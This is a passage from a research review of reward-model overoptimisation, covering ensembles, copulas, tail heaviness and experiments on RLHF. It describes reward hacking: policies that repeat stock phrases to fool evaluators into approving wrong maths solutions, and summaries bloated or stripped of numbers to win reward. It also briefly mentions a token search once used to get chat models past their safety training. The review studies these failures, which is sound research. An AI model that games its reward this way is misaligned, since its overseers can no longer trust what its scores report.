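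Gui and colleagues also find that, for a bounded goal and an independent error with a Student t distribution of tail index ν, the gain shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν) once n is large. They do not prove that this carries over to combined errors, but it seems likely. If it does, a thousandfold increase in n cuts the remaining gain to 10% of its earlier value for the mean of five independent errors, 46% for the median and 63% for the minimum. With the normal copula, the gain falls to about 22% for the median and 25% for the minimum. With errors that are extreme together a quarter of the time, it falls to 10% under all three rules.

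Their simulations suggest that a slow decline is easy to miss. With an index of 6 or less, the goal had clearly fallen from its peak by n = 512. With an index of 10 the results were mixed, and with an index of 30 the goal was still rising, although in theory it ends at the same average in all these cases. The median of five independent errors has an index of 9, so it would probably look safe in many tests of that size.

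### The state of copula-based theory

No published theorem seems to give the loss from optimising several proxies together in terms of their copula. Two arXiv searches for work on Goodhart's law, multiple proxies and copulas found only *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and the paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and both treat a single proxy. This is weak evidence that no such theorem exists, because the searches did not cover the wider web or the statistical literature on concomitants of order statistics. A concomitant is the value of one variable that accompanies a ranked value of another, such as the quality of the applicant with the highest score, so a relevant theorem could well exist in that literature under a different name.

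In *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, Bobbia and Stoev (2026) study a closely related problem, how best to combine several measurements to predict that an outcome will be extreme. If a rule predicts extreme outcomes as often as they occur, the share of its predictions that are correct tends to the tail-dependence coefficient between the combined score and the outcome as the threshold for an extreme outcome rises. They derive the best rule for several copulas, and it can differ from one copula to another.

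Suppose one applicant has two scores that are each exceeded once in 500 cases. Another has one score exceeded once in a million and one exceeded once in ten. If quality and both scores have a normal copula, the best rule converts the ranks to normal scores and takes a weighted sum. With equal weights, the first applicant gets 2.88 + 2.88 = 5.76 and the second 4.75 + 1.28 = 6.03, so the second ranks higher. With a Gumbel copula, the best rule turns each score into a rarity x, such as 500 for a score exceeded once in 500 cases, and ranks applicants by

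(x1^(−θ) + x2^(−θ))^(−1/θ)

With θ = 2, the first applicant gets about 354 and the second about 10. The Gumbel rule behaves like a softened minimum, so one very high score can't make up for an ordinary one.

This is a copula-based theory of combining rules, but it counts correct alarms and does not measure the average goal value of those selected. With jointly normal variables, for example, the share of correct alarms tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, while the average goal value of the selected group keeps rising.

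Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove a limit on the accuracy of combined votes on true-or-false questions. They assume that the models' errors have a normal copula with the same correlation for every pair. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, even the best way of combining infinitely many votes is wrong about 12% of the time. This result expresses the effect of shared error directly in terms of a copula, but it does not cover selecting candidates by their scores. Afrin and Shihab do study selection, but their finite-search guarantees from August 2026 assume light tails, and they say explicitly that a covariance does not certify how the tail behaves.

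A complete theorem would have to include the copula of the errors, how heavy each error's tail is, how the errors depend on the goal, and how many candidates the optimiser searches. Suppose five errors are always equal to each other and independent of a normally distributed goal. If each error is normal, stronger selection raises the expected goal without limit, but if each follows a power law, the expected goal returns to its average. The copula is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the outcome alone.

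## What experiments with several reward signals show

To test these ideas on AI systems, researchers need to know the true value of every answer, and paying people to judge hundreds of thousands of answers is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used the "gold" reward model described earlier, which had 6 billion parameters, to stand in for people. They used 100,000 of its judgements about which of two answers was better to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Since the gold model can score any answer cheaply, they could follow the true score throughout optimisation. But the gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results might not carry over to human judgement.

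With best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The first term is the gain from optimisation and the second is the damage from it, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimising against them did less damage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fits a different formula, based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and finds that this formula works across proxy sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

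These scaling experiments optimise one proxy at a time. The first experiments with several rewards date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are tiny by today's standards.

### Two rewards for one conversation

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the model's reply matches the wording of a real reply, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the two replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

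They defined the true goal as the average of six automatic measures, three of word overlap and three of diversity and length. They chose these measures to make Goodhart's law hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows what happens to two rewards when overoptimisation occurs, but not how often it occurs.

The researchers first trained the model on the METEOR and intent rewards separately, with five runs for each. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak a proxy point. To find the best pair of values, they plotted the evaluation scores from all ten runs against both rewards and fitted a surface. The surface was highest at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward alone. They conclude that correlation between the rewards significantly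 influences where overoptimisation begins.

The fitted surface only weakly supports that conclusion. It is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which can have 66 coefficients, and the data come from ten runs that trace two groups of curves. Much of the surface lies between or beyond those curves. Moskovitz and colleagues hid the regions with little data, using a method they call purely heuristic, but no run reached the surface's highest point.

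Even if the surface is right, correlation is only one possible reason for the difference. Suppose the true score is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which is highest when both rewards are 1. If training on x also raises y by half as much, the correlation moves the best x from 1 to 1.2. Now suppose the true score is x + y + xy − x² − y², which is also highest when both rewards are 1, and training on x leaves y at zero. The best x is then 0.5. The rewards don't move together here, and the difference arises because raising either one adds more to the true score when the other is high. Separating the two explanations would require varying the correlation, but the experiment used only one pair of rewards.

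A further test gives better evidence that the joint point matters. When the researchers trained the model to reach particular reward values, aiming for the joint point gave better results than aiming for the two separate points or for targets 10% higher or lower than the joint point. So an employer who finds the safe limits for interview scores and references separately may have the wrong limits for using both, whatever causes the difference.

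### Stopping each reward at its limit

Moskovitz and colleagues tried three ways of using these limits. The most literal capped each reward at its limit while the model maximised both. The other two kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to be at least its limit in one method and exactly its limit in the other.

All three methods adjust the weight on each reward during training. The weight goes up while the reward is below its target and comes down once the reward reaches it. In the exact version the weight can become negative, so training lowers a reward that is above its target.

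The exact and minimum versions had the best evaluation scores. The exact version finished slightly ahead, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its limit under the minimum version. The literal cap kept both rewards below their limits but gave worse results than the other two, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. In runs three times as long, the exact version was also more stable than ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the limits.

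The disadvantage is that someone has to measure the true goal to find the limits. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this work with a version that searches for good limits during a single run, though they point out that the range of achievable limits was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. The method doesn't require knowing how the errors are related, only checking the true goal at the level of optimisation the developer intends to use.

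### Five copies of one reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied ensembles of five reward models trained to measure the same thing, whereas METEOR and intent measure different things. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the data.

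The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores. One is the mean. Another, which they call worst-case optimisation, is the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, is

mean − λ · variance

where the variance is that of the five scores for one answer, and λ (a weight here, not tail dependence) sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies the three rules to three invented answers.

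| Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean is the same for the first and second answers, although one model may have made a large error on the second. The other two rules penalise the second answer. No rule penalises the third answer if it is a bad one that all five models overrate.

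In the main best-of-n experiment, with reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, all three ensembles ended about 30% above the average single reward model on the gold score. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters, the advantage rose to about 75% (up to 70% in the abstract). With these noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the other two rules.

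Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which did lower the gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. When they optimised the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value, but with the uncertainty penalty it rose by only about 20%. Optimising the mean therefore led to answers that some models overrated and others didn't, and the penalty largely prevented this. This is good evidence that the models had private errors and that a conservative rule can control them. It isn't evidence about shared errors,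 because those don't make the models disagree.

Another limitation is that the researchers flipped labels at random, so the mistakes did not favour any particular kind of answer. But human raters who like long answers overrate them, and every model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same.

### Errors that survive a new pretraining run

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They asked whether an ensemble is better when its members differ more. A reward model is usually a language model that is first trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and then trained to score answers (fine-tuning). Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text. They fine-tuned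 each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

On ordinary test data the 25 models performed almost equally well. For summaries of Reddit posts, for example, models of the largest size had a 71.4% chance of choosing the summary that people preferred, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25. But on both tasks with human preference data, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. A model with different pretraining also gave the chosen answer a much lower score than the model that had picked it. Models with the same pretraining as the first model scored that answer higher than models with different pretraining did, so they shared more of the first model's errors.

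An ensemble of five models with different pretraining should therefore cancel more error than an ensemble of five that differ only in fine-tuning, and it did so in the experiments. The next figures are for summaries chosen by best-of-n selection using the largest reward models. The win rate is how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model.

| What selects the summary | Win rate |
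|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five that differ in pretraining | 90% |

The combining rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was generally worse, though it slightly outperformed the mean with the smaller models on the summary task. This is roughly what we would expect if private errors had light tails, because taking the minimum then reduces accuracy for protection that isn't needed. The largest n was 64, so the test could not have shown any advantage that appears only at much larger n.

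Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the score being optimised kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. However, the larger model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors, just as a senior interviewer could share the errors of the interviewers she had trained. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had a separate language model, which had not seen those data, judge the outputs as well. Under reinforcement learning, this judge detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model had.

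The researchers then looked for errors that no ensemble had removed, and found five:

- When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
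- When they trained a model to write factually consistent news summaries, the summaries became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers.

The last two changes are easy to understand, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble gave such summaries higher scores, and the ensembles helped only slightly on this task. The Reddit summaries became too long partly because people in the human data preferred slightly longer ones, but reinforcement learning made them far longer than any that people had judged. The lists are more puzzling because the human data showed no preference for them. When used singly, three of the five reward models in the ensemble also led to about 50% lists, so even using the median of their scores could have failed to prevent this.

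Eisenstein and colleagues offer a general explanation. Ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well for answers that resemble the training data, but they can underestimate it for answers that are far from it. Optimisation leads to extremal Goodhart with a shared error, because it moves the answers to regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Eisenstein and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Coste and colleagues, who say that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, even though the members of their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning. But the two experiments differed in several ways. Coste and colleagues used artificial labels with random errors, while most of Eisenstein's reward models learned from real human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each model roughly to convergence for every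 penalty weight, whereas Coste and colleagues measured scores during training. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a model can reach a given KL divergence and still be underoptimised, so longer training could lead to problems that don't appear in a shorter run.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, lists several of these attempts. One gives a single large network several final layers, each producing a score. Another uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters for each member, and this worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The methods that need the fewest resources share nearly the whole network among the members. If Eisenstein and colleagues are right about pretraining, such members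 will also share many of their errors, so combining their scores will help little.

### Four evaluators and falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used language models from different developers as evaluators. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" without showing it the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

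At first the model evaluated its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost as fast as when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key. But when they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

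The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base. The reward rose more smoothly, which suggests that averaging removed some of the noise specific to each evaluator. But accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to use stock phrases that led most of the evaluators to approve wrong solutions.

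This happened even though averaging logarithms penalises a single low probability much more than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.31. The model would therefore have received a lower reward if any of the four had reliably given "Yes" a very low probability.

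Heavy tails can't explain the collapse either. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no solution could earn an enormous reward. If we count a correct solution as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the error is also bounded above. The collapse happened because the evaluators made the same error about wrong solutions. An error that raised the rewards of right and wrong solutions equally would not have led the model to produce wrong ones.

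A small amount of outside evidence helped more than the extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts went back to self-evaluation but showed the evaluator the right answer for some training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator saw answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw answers for 1%. They suggest that these answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

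The logarithm may also help. Suppose a stock phrase in a wrong solution gets 0.09 more reward than an honest correct solution on each unchecked problem, or about 8.9 more over 99 problems. If the same trick loses 10 on the one checked problem, because the evaluator gives "Yes" a tiny probability and the logarithm turns that into a large negative number, the trick lowers the total reward. An employer can do something similar by giving a few randomly chosen applicants a paid trial, provided that an applicant who fails loses much more than she could gain by charming the interviewers.

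The test covered one small model and one set of easy problems, and stronger evaluators might be harder to fool. Rentschler and Roberts plot the collapse but do not state how far accuracy fell. Still, their result agrees with Afrin and Shihab's finding that four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Rentschler and Roberts also ran a search long enough to find the weaknesses their evaluators shared.

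They also combined questions about different parts of a goal, as Moskovitz and colleagues had done with METEOR and intent. When they added a question about whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long, solutions became nearly half as long with no significant loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained the model on reading-comprehension questions and rewarded it both for matching the answer key and for giving answers that the text supported. Compared with rewarding only the match, this raised its score from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test in which the text contradicts common knowledge. But average accuracy on the original kinds of questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and nearly two thirds of that fall came from one of the eight data sets, where accuracy halved. Neither experiment shows whether the combined reward would keep working under longer optimisation.

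### The tails of two reward models

None of these experiments measured how heavy the tails of the errors were. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the rewards from two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had no gold score, so they used the reward as a substitute for the error. A heavy tail in the error would normally produce one in the reward too, unless the goal happened to cancel that tail.

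They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. Since no sensible model writes random text, they also had a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 shorter texts, which they scored with Starling. They compared the results with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of how heavy a tail is. It uses the k largest values and the next largest after them:

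H = average of ln(each of the k largest values / the next largest value)

If the tail is a power law with index α, H settles near 1/α as the estimate moves further into the tail. With an index of 5, for example, H stays near 0.20. For a standard normal variable, H keeps falling, from about 0.29 for the top 10% of values to 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. A single value of H could come from either kind of tail, so we have to check whether H levels off. H also changes when the same number is added to every reward, which is awkward for reward models because that shift doesn't change which answer is best.

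| Reward model and texts | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.4-billion-parameter model, random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling, texts from the chat model | Approximately normal; H did not level off |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal; H near 0.20 in places but fluctuating |

Only the last case is ambiguous. If H had really settled at 0.20, the tail would be heavy, with an index of 5. Kwa and colleagues consider the result consistent with a light tail, and give more weight to the texts from the chat model because developers start from models that write sensible text.

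Random sampling can miss rare failures. If one text in 100,000 received an extremely high reward, a sample of 16,000 would include none about 85% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high rewards directly, using a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. This method was originally a way to find inputs that make chat models ignore their safety training.

The best text that the search found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an ordinary average of about −0.33 (the paper omits the minus sign, but its result requires one). The text was also so improbable that the natural logarithm of its probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only 0.026. For the same KL divergence, a developer could keep only the best of every 630,000 ordinary answers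 from the chat model, which would raise the average by almost 5 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem on KL penalties requires.

This is reasonable but limited evidence that these two models did not have dangerously heavy tails. There are more than 10^2000 possible texts of that length, and a better search might find higher rewards. Both models are also several years old. Developers can rule out heavy upper tails by using a bounded reward, as Rentschler and Roberts did, but their experiment shows that a bounded reward can still fail.

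If the tails are light, the fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the error depended on the goal. The failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found fit this explanation, because the same flaw that leads reward models to overrate a summary, such as being twice as long or leaving out every number, can also make the summary worse. However, Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure the relationship between error and quality, so this is an interpretation of their examples.

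### From single tails to joint tails

Measuring reward models one at a time can't show whether they make their largest errors on the same answers. That depends on the copula of their errors, which is separate from how heavy-tailed each model's errors are.

Of these experiments, the one by Eisenstein and colleagues comes closest to measuring joint extremes. They recorded how one reward model scored the answer that another had picked as the best of n. This covers the upper end of the distribution, but it gives an average score, not the probability that both models' scores are extreme. They also calculated rank correlations between reward models, using five summaries of each post at different stages of reinforcement learning. These correlations fell during training, especially between reward models with different pretraining.

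The models' errors may not have become more independent, even though the correlations fell. In the same kind of training, the summaries became longer because the reward models all gave extra points for length. Rank correlations within a post may not reveal this shared error. If all five summaries of a post are far too long, the extra points raise all five scores and hardly affect their order. The models can then rank the summaries differently while overrating them all.

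Estimating tail dependence directly requires each proxy's error on the same answers, and therefore a true score for each answer. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' design provides that score. In their best-of-n experiments, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxies and the gold model. Of these 12.5 million answers, 12,500 would be in the top 0.1% for any one proxy's error. If that proxy's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with a second proxy's, about 675 of those 12,500 answers would also be in the top 0.1% for the second proxy's error under the normal copula, and about 3,250 under the Student t copula described earlier. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the effective sample would be smaller, but a difference of that size should still be easy to detect.

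Such an estimate would measure the reward models' errors relative to the gold model, which may share some of those errors. It would also apply only to answers from the original language model. Reinforcement learning produces answers that the original model would almost never write, such as the formulaic solutions that fooled four evaluators, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement on the trained model's answers.
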